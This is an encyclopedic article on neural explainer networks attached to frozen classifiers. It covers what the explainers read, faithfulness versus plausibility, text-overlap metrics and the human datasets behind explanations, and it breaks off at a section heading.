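# Explainer networks trained on top of a frozen classifier

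## What is an explainer attached to a frozen classifier?

An explainer attached to a frozen classifier is a second neural network that learns to give reasons for the classifier's decisions. The classifier has already finished training and no longer changes, so adding the explainer does not affect its labels. In an early example, *InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) trained a network to sort photographs of birds into 200 species, then added another that writes a sentence about each decision. For a picture of a Scott's oriole, one version of the explainer produced "this bird has wings that are black and has a yellow belly".

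That independence makes the method attractive, but it also raises the question of whether the explainer's sentence has anything to do with how the classifier produced the label.

### Classifier and explainer

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, here a photograph, and returns a probability for every class it can choose from. It computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and passes the result through a simple non-linear function; the numbers that come out are the layer's activations. Barratt gives a small example, a network with one hidden layer:

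$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{relu}(W_2 x + b_2) + b_1)$$

Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities, positive numbers that sum to one. Training sets the values in $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, which are the network's weights. Each photograph gives three groups of numbers: the input, the hidden activations and the probabilities. A person can make little sense of thousands of such numbers, but Barratt thought another network might do better. InterpNET therefore joins all three groups into one long vector, $r(x)$, and feeds it to the explainer.

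Training needs a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. For a picture of an oriole, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "oriole" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. A network that writes sentences learns the same way, except that it has a loss at each position, which depends on the probability it gave to the target sentence's word there.

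Barratt's statement of the problem starts from triples $(x, y, E(x,y))$: an input, its correct label, and an explanation of why that input has that label. Write $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the explainer's. The classifier has already learned $\theta$ from inputs and labels. The explainer $g$ then learns by solving

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i L_E\big(g_\phi(r_\theta(x_i)),\, E(x_i, y_i)\big), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

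where $L_E$ is the explanation loss and $r_\theta(x)$ is whatever the explainer reads, perhaps only the probabilities $f(x)$, perhaps the hidden activations as well. Only $\phi$ moves. So $f(x)$ is the same for every $x$ before and after, provided that the engineers also fix the running averages that some kinds of layer store and use to rescale their activations.

In each triple, $E$ explains the correct label, but an explainer in use has to explain the label that the classifier actually gave. Suppose the classifier mistakes a training photograph of a vireo for a warbler. The explainer receives the activations that led to "warbler", but its target sentence is about a vireo, so its loss falls when it describes a vireo, whatever the classifier predicted.

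### Neighbouring methods

Camburu's (2020) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divides explanation methods into post-hoc and self-explanatory. A post-hoc method is separate from the model it explains, which is already trained and fixed. A self-explanatory model contains both a predicting module and an explaining module. Designers generally train the two jointly, so the explaining module influences the predictions. In one such model that Camburu describes, the explaining module selects a few words from a text and passes only those to the predicting module, so the explanation limits what the prediction can be based on.

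An explainer on a frozen classifier is post-hoc by this definition. Camburu notes that most systems that explain themselves in sentences are self-explanatory, and the explainer's output often looks like theirs. But its explanations lack the link to the prediction that a self-explanatory system's explanations have.

The line between the families is not always clear. Camburu classes the bird system in *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) as self-explanatory, and Hendricks and colleagues call it a joint model of classification and language. But it is closer to the frozen arrangement than the label "self-explanatory" suggests, because they took their image features from an already trained bird classifier and describe minimising their loss over the weights of the explanation network.

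Attribution methods are the most common post-hoc alternative. They give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction. In Camburu's example, a model rates the sentence "The movie was very good" at four stars out of five, and an attribution might assign 3 to "good" and 1 to "very", which add up to the prediction. These methods need no example explanations, and most of them train nothing. LIME is a partial exception, because it fits a small linear model for every input, using the classifier's predictions on copies of the input with parts blanked out. The scores come from the classifier's own behaviour, but they may not describe it well, and Camburu built tests to check whether they do. They also cannot put a reason into words. If an attribution highlights the area around a bird's head, a reader can't tell whether the eye or the beak mattered, or whether it was the colour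 or the shape.

A trained explainer doesn't need human explanations either. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso et al., 2022) leaves the classifier unmodified and trains an explainer to highlight parts of the input. The training signal is how well a third network, the "student", predicts the classifier's outputs on inputs without highlights after learning from the highlights. Most work on explainers for frozen classifiers instead relies on supervised explanation data, the $E(x,y)$ in the formula above.

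A captioning network also reads an image and writes a sentence, but it learns from pairs $(x, E(x))$ with no label, so Barratt argues that it describes only the photograph and not the reasoning of any classifier. Hendricks and colleagues illustrate the difference with a western grebe, a water bird. A caption that mentions a large swimming bird with a white neck and black back is accurate, but it would fit a Laysan albatross just as well. A definition of the species is the same for every western grebe, so it may mention the eye even when the photograph doesn't show it. Their explanation has to mention features that are visible in the image and that distinguish the species. For the grebe, it mentions "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye", and the red eye rules out the albatross.

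On the bird data, an explainer differs less from a captioner than the notation suggests. Hendricks and colleagues stress that the sentences were collected as detailed descriptions of birds, not to explain a classification, and each image also has a species label. A captioner and an explainer can therefore learn from the same sentences. They differ in their input, and experiments have to show whether the classifier's activations add anything to the photograph.

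### Reasons to leave the classifier alone

The simplest reason to freeze the classifier is that somebody has already measured its accuracy. Training it jointly with an explainer may raise or lower that accuracy, so the old measurement would no longer apply. Camburu concludes that if a built-in explanation module makes a network noticeably worse at its task, one may prefer to train the network for the task alone and explain it afterwards.

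The argument gets stronger when an outside body has approved the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires many manufacturers to notify the agency at least 90 days before they market a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic classifier could easily be such a change. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

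The explainer is still subject to these rules when the classifier is frozen, because the regulation concerns the device, and a sentence on a radiologist's screen is part of the device. A convincing but wrong sentence might lead a doctor to accept a diagnosis she would otherwise have questioned, even though the diagnosis is the same as before. The manufacturer would still have to assess that risk, but could rely on the existing evidence about the classifier's accuracy. American regulators have not yet settled how they will treat explainers that compose free text. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

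Freezing the classifier also saves computation. Retraining a large classifier takes computing time and access to the original training data, which the people who want explanations may not have. A frozen classifier needs no weight updates, and its activations for a given input never change, so engineers can compute them once, store them and train the explainer on the stored copies. The saving is large when a small explainer is attached to a large classifier, but may be slight when the explainer is itself a large language model.

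### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which papers on explanation often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice means how closely it resembles one that a person would give or accept. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

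A classifier might recognise western grebes mainly by the water around them, because nearly all its training photographs of grebes show them swimming. If its explainer outputs "this bird has a red eye", the explanation is plausible: the bird does have a red eye, and the feature does mark the species, so a birdwatcher would accept it. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the eye had almost no effect on the prediction. "Because there is water in the picture" would be faithful. A birdwatcher would think it a poor reason, but it would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the classifier with a photograph of a grebe on land.

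Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system much like an explainer attached to a frozen classifier, in which an added component learns from textual explanations to generate text about a model's decision. They use it as an example of how plausibility and faithfulness can differ, writing that plausibility dominates in this case and "there is no faithfulness guarantee". The problem starts with the training data, because the people who wrote the target sentences could see the bird but not the network. Better-informed annotators could not easily fix this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need an explanation.

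Some people who build such systems do not aim for faithfulness. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They choose justification because it may help people who know little about computer vision. This aim is defensible if the reader is learning to tell birds apart. It is much harder to defend in the case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying text for the model's actual reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself, since an explanation can persuade whether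 or not the model was right.

Showing that explanations help users does not prove that they accurately describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be a false account of what the model did.

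They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so every method will eventually fail a strict test. It is more useful to ask how faithful a given explainer is, and on which inputs.

### Scores that compare texts

Most published results on explainers that write sentences are automatic scores that compare the generated sentence with one or more reference sentences written by people. Several of these scores count n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive words).

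- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the generated sentence's n-grams also occur in the reference.
- METEOR matches individual words and, as Hendricks and colleagues describe it, also accepts synonyms from the lexical database WordNet.
- CIDEr counts shared n-grams but gives more weight to those that are rare in the data set, so that "red eye" earns more than "this bird".
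- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- BERTScore compares the words through numerical representations from the language model BERT, so a paraphrase can score well with few words in common.

If the reference is "this bird has a red eye and a white neck" and an explainer produces "this bird has a red beak and a white neck", nine of the ten words match, as do seven of the nine two-word runs, and the longest common subsequence is nine words long. The explainer's sentence scores well on these measures of overlap, although it replaces the one feature that identified the species with a false one.

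That is a weakness in the scores even as measures of plausibility. They provide no information about faithfulness, because the classifier isn't used to calculate them. Replacing it with one that worked in an entirely different way, while keeping the same photographs and sentences, would leave every score unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided gold labels in any test of faithfulness, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do and shift the evaluation towards plausibility.

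## What does the explainer read, and what does it produce?

The explainer's only link to the frozen classifier is the numbers the classifier passes to it. If it receives only the final probabilities, it has little information beyond the label, but if it receives the outputs of every layer, it can describe almost anything in the picture, including things that had no effect on the label. The choice of which outputs to pass therefore limits both how detailed an explanation can be and how closely it can depend on the prediction.

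### Class probabilities

Reading only the classifier's output gives the explainer the least information, but it is the easiest option to set up because many commercial classifiers return only probabilities. Some return only the winning label. In the bird task, the explainer would then receive one of 200 possible inputs, less than eight bits of information, so it would have to explain every image classified as a western grebe in the same way.

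The full list of probabilities contains more information about an image than the top class and its probability. Two photographs may both get 0.95 for "western grebe", while the remaining 0.05 goes mostly to a loon in one and to a gull in the other. That difference reflects something about the bird's shape or colour. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a network to rebuild images from what a classifier had computed about them. It could recover colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

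The repository *Code to reproduce InterpNET* includes an output-only setting, which Barratt ran on a classifier with one hidden layer. In this setting, the explainer gets all its information about the photograph from the classifier's output. It can still mention a grebe's red eye when the classifier relied on the water, because the training sentences for that species mention red eyes.

When the explainer is a language model, it can receive the classifier's probabilities as text. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) built a classifier that reads two passages and predicts whether a particular annotator would say that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One of their two explainers is the pretrained language model Flan-T5, whose prompt contains both passages and some details about the annotator. During training the prompt also contains the annotator's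 own labels, but in use it contains the classifier's three probabilities instead. Flan-T5 could therefore write a sensible explanation from the passages alone, without using the classifier's probabilities. In one published example, the probabilities appeared in the output only as an extra sentence at the end: "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)".

### One hidden layer

Hidden layers hold more detail than the output, and early ones hold more than late ones. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) reconstructed images from successive layers of a convolutional network, a type of image classifier that slides small filters across the picture. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers all resembled the original photograph but became blurrier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers that follow, which have 4,096 numbers each, were composed of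 parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Some of those parts were still recognisable in a reconstruction from the network's last 1,000 numbers.

This richness lets the explainer mention information that the classifier's final layer doesn't use in its prediction. Suppose the last hidden layer produces a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers, and the classifier computes its 200 class scores as $Wz + b$ before applying softmax. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and 200 scores have 199 independent differences. So $z$ can change in at least $1024 - 199 = 825$ independent directions without altering any probability. The explainer can still read those directions, so if one of them encodes the background, the explanation can mention the background.

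*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduces TEXTER, which uses an attribution technique to pick out the six hidden units that contributed most to the predicted class. It then generates a synthetic image that strongly activates those units and selects, from a list of about 130 candidates, the phrases that best fit that image. For one image classified as "cat", TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that matches the whole hidden vector to phrases returned "cushions".

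TEXTER doesn't learn from example explanations, so it belongs with the neighbouring methods, but its results are relevant to any explainer that reads a hidden vector. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier still gave the right class for the synthetic images. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 0.11 with ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Adding a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the hidden vector so that only a few units are active at a time, raised ViT's accuracy to 0.99. This suggests that the transformer's individual hidden units were a poor guide to what the prediction depended on.

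Surplus information in a hidden layer can also be useful. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018), in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, started from a frozen network that detects hip fractures in pelvic X-rays about as well as a radiologist. They trained an explainer on the network's last activation map, an 8 × 8 grid with 412 numbers in each cell. The explainer is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that writes one word at a time and carries a state from each word to the next. At every word it computes a weight for each of the 64 cells, so different words can draw on different parts of the X-ray.

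Gale and colleagues built their target sentences from a radiologist's labels, because the original reports varied too much in wording and content. The radiologist labelled all 4,010 fractures with a few descriptive terms in less than three hours, and the researchers turned the labels into sentences with a fixed grammar and a 26-word vocabulary. Each sentence describes how far the bone has moved, whether it has broken into several pieces, whether one part has been driven into another, and where along the neck of the femur the break lies. The detector had learned from labels that gave the fracture's location but none of these other features. Even so, when the radiologist reviewed 200 test fractures, 98% of the generated sentences described the fracture's character appropriately, compared with 78% of the original reports, which often left it out. The generated sentences did worse than the reports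 on location, at 90% compared with 99%, usually because they named a neighbouring part of the bone.

So the frozen detector had encoded how far a bone was displaced, although nobody had trained it to output that. This doesn't show that displacement influenced its decisions.

Five doctors then rated explanations for 30 of the fractures on a scale from 1 to 10. Heat maps of the important pixels averaged 4.4, the generated sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8. Gale and colleagues had asked the doctors to imagine that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, but every case was a fracture, so the ratings don't show how doctors would react to a fluent sentence attached to a false alarm. Gale and colleagues aimed for the kind of explanation doctors already accept from each other, and they concede that such explanations "may not accurately reflect the decision making process".

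More recent work on fractures has moved away from the two-part design. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) is a single vision-language model that writes the report, and its developers derive the fracture finding from the text. Such a system has no separate classifier whose decision the text could misrepresent. In the developers' internal test, 57% of the reports were acceptable without revision.

### Several layers joined together

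InterpNET gives the explainer everything from the classifier's input to its output. The input is not the raw photograph. An image network has already converted each picture into 8,192 numbers by compact bilinear pooling, which multiplies pairs of visual features together, adds up the products over the whole image and compresses the result. The classifier takes these numbers through fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. With one hidden layer, the joined vector is $r(x) = [f_1, f_2, f_3]$, where $f_1$ is the image feature, $f_2$ the hidden activations and $f_3$ the class probabilities. If the hidden layer has 1,024 units, to take a convenient size, then $r(x)$ has

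$$8192 + 1024 + 200 = 9416$$

numbers for the 200 bird species. A second hidden layer of the same size, which is another configuration in the repository, would bring it to 10,440.

The image feature $f_1$ makes up 87% of the 9,416 numbers. The classifier computes the hidden activations $f_2$ and the probabilities $f_3$ from $f_1$ with fixed weights, so they add no information that $f_1$ lacks. They may still help, because the classifier has already organised that information by species, and an explainer with a limited number of training sentences might never learn to extract it from $f_1$ alone. But an explainer with access to $f_1$ can also write its entire sentence from $f_1$ and ignore the classifier's own computation, and the explanation loss does not discourage this.

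The explainer that turns $r(x)$ into a sentence is a stack of two LSTMs. Barratt took the arrangement from image captioning, where *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (2014) had introduced it. The first LSTM receives only the previous word, $y_{t-1}$, converted into a vector by a learned table $W_e$. Its state summarises the sentence so far. The second receives that state together with $r(x)$, and a final layer converts its own state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

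$$h^{(1)}_t = \mathrm{LSTM}_1\big(W_e y_{t-1},\, h^{(1)}_{t-1}\big)$$

$$h^{(2)}_t = \mathrm{LSTM}_2\big([h^{(1)}_t, r(x)],\, h^{(2)}_{t-1}\big)$$

$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_o h^{(2)}_t + b_o\big)$$

When the explainer generates the sentence "this bird has a red eye", the first LSTM's state after "this bird has a red" reflects an unfinished description that needs a noun. That state would be the same for any photograph. The second LSTM combines it with $r(x)$ and should make "eye" more probable than "beak" if the bird is a grebe. The program adds the chosen word to the sentence and repeats the step until it produces an end marker. During training, the previous word always comes from the human sentence, but in use it comes from the explainer's own output, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

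The LSTM receives $r(x)$ again at every word, so it doesn't have to keep the image in its memory. In one captioning experiment, a system had to find the right image for a caption among 1,000, and keeping the image out of the first LSTM made little difference. With the first LSTM handling only language, the system ranked the right image first 25.0% of the time, compared with 23.4% for two LSTMs that both received the image and 25.2% for a single LSTM.

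Laying layers end to end works when they are as small as Barratt's, but a single early layer in a standard ResNet-50 contains about 800,000 numbers. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) averages each layer over all positions in the image, which leaves one vector per layer, and passes these vectors as a short sequence to a small transformer. The transformer produces ten prefix vectors, which take the place of word vectors at the start of a language model's input and steer what it writes. The vision network and the language model are both frozen, and only the network that connects them is trained.

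Reading several layers improved the descriptions. With features from all the chosen layers of a vision transformer, they reached a CIDEr score of 86.3 against human captions, compared with 75.9 when the same explainer read only the last layer. It could work from one layer only because Dani and colleagues had randomly left out layers during training. An explainer that had always received the full set scored 4.7 when given just the last layer. An explainer trained with layers left out can also describe a single layer at a single position. For one photograph, it described a late layer of a ResNet-50 as "pizza on a wooden table" and an earlier one as "a plate of food at the table".

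The scores also depend on the frozen network. Dani and colleagues attached the same type of explainer to two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet's category labels and the other on images paired with text. The CIDEr score was 65.7 for the first and 78.4 for the second. An explainer has trouble describing what its classifier never learned to encode, however fluent the explainer is. But their explainer learns from ordinary captions and isn't given the predicted class, so its sentences describe what a layer contains without showing how the network used it.

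### Attention maps

An explainer can also read a transformer's attention weights. Each layer has several units called heads, which run in parallel. For every position in the text, each head computes a set of weights that determine how much information that position takes from each other position. The weights show where information went but not what it was.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes ExpNet, which reads only attention weights from a frozen BERT classifier. BERT, a transformer for text, puts a special marker in front of every text and classifies the text from that marker's final vector. For each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), ExpNet takes two weights from each of the 12 attention heads in BERT's last layer: how strongly the marker attends to the word, and how strongly the word attends to the marker. These 24 numbers pass through 16 hidden units to a single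 output between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a person would mark the word as important. ExpNet has 417 adjustable numbers in total.

The explainer highlights words in the text but does not write a sentence. In a review that reads "the movie was very good", it might mark only "good". Mihaila notes that scoring words one at a time can miss expressions such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on the combination of words. The explainer also cannot record which label a word favours, because an attention weight has no direction for or against a label.

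Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third, choosing from film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability and hate speech. The measure was F1, which reaches 1 only when the explainer marks exactly the words that people marked. ExpNet scored 0.398, 0.468 and 0.473 on the three tasks, while the best existing attribution methods scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396. On grammar, random marking scored 0.387, higher than every existing method. Part of ExpNet's lead may come from being able to mark any number of words, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number per text. On a measure based only on whether important words rank above unimportant ones, some of the older methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

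The most informative test of where to connect the explainer compared attention weights with BERT's hidden vectors. An explainer that read the hidden vectors scored 0.352, 0.198 and 0.334 on the three tasks, well below the one that read attention weights, and adding the hidden vectors to the attention weights lowered the scores on all three. This may be more because hidden vectors transfer poorly between tasks than because they lack useful information. Mihaila fine-tuned a separate BERT for each task, so a hidden vector's meaning could change from one task to the next, while a rule such as "words that the marker attends to are important" could carry over. An explainer trained and used on a single task might do better with the hidden vectors. Attention also leaves out part of the computation, and Mihaila acknowledges that it may give an incomplete picture of models that do much of their processing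 in the layers between attention steps.

### Language models in place of the LSTM

An LSTM like Barratt's has to learn English from the explanation data along with the rest of the task. A pretrained language model already writes fluently, so the remaining task is to convert the classifier's numbers into input the language model can use.

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) trains only the translator, a three-layer network between a frozen ViT classifier and a frozen text decoder. The ViT represents an image as 577 vectors of 768 numbers each, about 443,000 numbers in all. The translator converts these vectors into the decoder's input format, and the decoder writes a sentence. Training compares this sentence with a human caption and adjusts the translator, over some 14 million image-text pairs.

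A frozen decoder may mention an object that the classifier never encoded, because such objects usually appear in similar sentences. Taghanaki and colleagues deal with this by sampling 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words for every image and keeping only the most frequent words. The resulting word cloud is cruder than a sentence, but a single invented object is less likely to affect it. For one group of fish images, the most prominent word was "water", ahead of anything to do with fish. They infer that the classifier likely relied on water as a shortcut. The word cloud shows that the vector encodes water, but it can't establish on its own that the classifier relied on it, because the translator never receives the predicted label and is trained to describe the image. Counting also wouldn't remove words that the decoder tends to produce for every kitchen or every beach, since they appear in most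 of the samples.

The second explainer of Sarumi and colleagues connects the two models more directly than their text prompt does. They call it a prefixed bridge. For each pair of passages and each annotator, the frozen classifier has computed a vector

$$z = [h, u, m]$$

in which $h$ represents the two passages, $u$ is a set of 64 learned numbers that identify the annotator, and $m$ encodes the annotator's demographic details. The bridge is a two-layer network that converts $z$ into a sequence of vectors, each as long as one of Flan-T5's word vectors, and the program places them in front of the prompt. The classifier stays fixed while both the bridge and Flan-T5 are trained. The language model can therefore adapt to the prefix, which TExplain's decoder cannot do.

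The internal vector made little difference to the text. Compared with the annotators' explanations, the bridge scored 24.0 on ROUGE-L and the prompt-only explainer scored 24.5. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the bridge scored 53.4 and the prompt-only explainer 51.0. With 50 test items, four annotators and no significance test, neither difference supports a firm conclusion. A small difference would not be surprising, because Flan-T5 receives the prompt in both designs, which contains most of the information it needs. *CAuSE* (2025) tries to make the explanation depend more on the classifier's vector by requiring a copy of the classifier's final part to recover the predicted label from the explanation.

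### Regions and contrasts

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) combine a sentence with a highlighted region of the image. Their answering model takes a photograph and a question, such as "Is this a healthy meal?", and chooses one of 3,000 answers. The explainer receives the image features, the question and the predicted answer. It first computes a weight for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid over the image, which gives the highlighted region. It then averages the image features using those weights and passes the result to an LSTM, which writes the sentence. The explainer learns the weights without being shown where to point, only because good weights help it write better sentences.

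This system only partly fits the frozen-classifier setup. For question answering, Park and colleagues trained the answering model first, then either froze it or kept adjusting it while the explainer learned. For their second task, recognising what a person in a photograph is doing, they trained both parts together.

The explainer's attention map improves the text. With the map, CIDEr rose from 66.3 to 73.4 on question answering and from 33.3 to 58.7 on activities. It is less clear what can be learned from the map about the answering model, which has its own attention map. Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had outlined as evidence. On question answering, the explainer's map had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the human regions, and the answering model's map had 0.22. On activities, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01. The explainer has learned a new map that better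 suits the human sentences, so in many cases the patch it highlights is not the place the answering model relied on.

Another kind of output answers the question of why the classifier chose one label over a particular alternative. Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos*, explain why a video is, for instance, a pole vault and not a long jump. The answer is an attribute, "using pole", together with a box that follows the pole from frame to frame. They freeze a video classifier and take activations from its last two convolutional layers, which still preserve position and time. For every combination of a class $c$ and an attribute $s$, the explainer computes a score $m_{c,s}$ at each position in each frame. It then subtracts the score for the rejected class from the score for the predicted one and adds up the differences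 along the path $R$ of the box:

$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_{(i,j,t) \in R} \big(m_{\text{pos},s}[i,j,t] - m_{\text{neg},s}[i,j,t]\big)\Big)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position, $t$ gives the frame, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If a point on the pole scores 2.0 for "pole vault, using pole" and −0.5 for "long jump, using pole", it contributes the difference, 2.5. A patch of grass with equal scores for both contributes nothing. The explainer searches for the attribute and path with the highest total. Trying every path would take far too long, so the explainer builds up the best one frame by frame.

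During training, Kanehira and colleagues draw the "predicted" class from the classifier's probabilities instead of using the correct labels. A video that the classifier mistakes for a long jump can then serve as an example of a long jump, which avoids part of the mismatch in Barratt's training triples. The attributes still come from people who watched the video.

Since the output includes a region, the researchers could test it by blanking out that region and running the frozen classifier again. On a set of Olympic sports videos, the probability of the predicted class fell in 89% of cases, compared with 76% when they blanked out the centre of the frame. On a second set of everyday actions, it fell in 88% of cases, compared with 68% for boxes that marked the whole action. They also checked whether the rejected class named in the explanation was among the three classes that gained the most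 probability after the blanking. For the strongest rivals, it was in 62% and 64% of cases on the two sets, compared with 45% when they blanked out the comparison regions instead.

The attributes did less well. Kanehira and colleagues compared each region with boxes that people had drawn around the attributes. The best-matching box belonged to the attribute in the explanation only 13% of the time on the sports videos and 14% on the everyday actions, compared with 2% for random attributes. So although the region measurably affected the classifier's output, the attribute attached to it usually didn't describe what a person would have seen there.

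## Where does the explanation data come from, and whose reasons does it record?

An explainer learns what counts as a reason from its target explanations, most of which come from people. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that more than 90% relied on human annotators. The annotators typically justify the true label of an input, without reference to any classifier.

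### Descriptions of what is visible

InterpNET learned from bird sentences that were originally collected for a different task, recognising a species from written descriptions without training on photographs of it. For *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write ten sentences about each of 11,788 photographs. The workers received three example sentences and a diagram naming the parts of a bird. They had to use at least ten words and describe only the bird's appearance. They were told not to name the species, even if they knew it, and not to mention the background or what the bird was doing.

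Barratt treats these sentences as explanations because they mention features that distinguish one class from another. The original experiments by Reed and colleagues partly support this. When choosing among 50 species it had never trained on, their system was right 56.8% of the time using the sentences, compared with 50.9% using hand-coded attributes. But it could use hundreds of sentences per species, and a single sentence may distinguish very little. For example, InterpNET's explanation for a tree sparrow, "this bird has wings that are brown and has a white belly", fits many other birds.

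The instructions also limit what an explainer can learn to mention. Suppose again that a classifier recognises grebes by the water around them. If the workers followed the rule about backgrounds, no target sentence mentions water, so the explainer has no example of the true reason to learn from, however clearly the classifier's activations encode it.

### Justifications of the correct answer

Park and colleagues collected two datasets of justifications because they considered descriptions insufficient. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs about images. They favoured questions that people had judged too hard for children under nine, because questions such as "What color is the banana?" leave little to explain. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. ACT-X has three explanations for each of 18,030 images of people,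 covering 397 activities. The annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the correct activity already filled in.

For a photograph of a man juggling, the description mentions his pink shirt and grey pants, while the explanation mentions two balls in his hands and two in the air. When the explainer was trained on explanations, judges rated 45% of the sentences it generated for VQA-X as at least equal to the human ones, compared with 35% when the same explainer was trained on descriptions. Park and colleagues call its output a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person's account of why another person did something.

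The other large image dataset, e-SNLI-VE, started out as text. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found about 10% wrong or uninformative. The figure was almost 20% for entailment, partly because annotators often just repeated the premise.

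The premises were captions of photographs, so the photographs could replace them. This swap made many labels wrong, because a photograph shows more than its caption. For example, nobody can tell from the caption "A man and woman getting married" whether the couple is inside a church, so the original label is neutral. The photograph shows an outdoor wedding, so the label should be contradiction. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) corrected many of the wrong labels and added explanations. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a much larger version with about 430,000 pairs.

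Kayser and colleagues found that about 39% of the neutral labels were wrong, and that only 42% of the borrowed explanations were both correct and relevant to the photograph. They automatically filtered out many of the bad ones, such as those calling a word a "synonym", and collected new explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. Judges then accepted 83% of the explanations at least weakly, compared with 91% for VQA-X. The training explanations still come from people who read a caption instead of seeing the photograph, while the classifier receives the photograph without the caption.

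### Annotators who explain their own labels

In ACT-X and e-SNLI, people justify a label that they were given. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 premise-hypothesis pairs themselves and explain each label they chose in one sentence, which gave 1,933 explanations. Because two annotators may choose the same label for different reasons, Sarumi and colleagues trained annotator-specific explainers. They used a slightly smaller release of this dataset, with 488 items and 1,891 explanations.

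*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, treats these explanations as a record of the annotators' reasoning at the time rather than later rationalisation. They are certainly closer to that reasoning than explanations of somebody else's label. The annotators mostly kept their views in a second round, at least a month after the first. Each judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and on average they accepted 89% of their own. In one exception, the premise mentioned newspaper preprints at "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator had chosen contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that explanation, although two of the other annotators accepted it.

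The second round tested whether the explanations made sense, not whether they gave the annotator's actual reasons. The rejected sentence may record exactly how the annotator went wrong, and an accepted one may be a good argument that the annotator thought of only after choosing the label. Even a perfect record would give the annotator's reasons, not the classifier's.

### Targets made by machines

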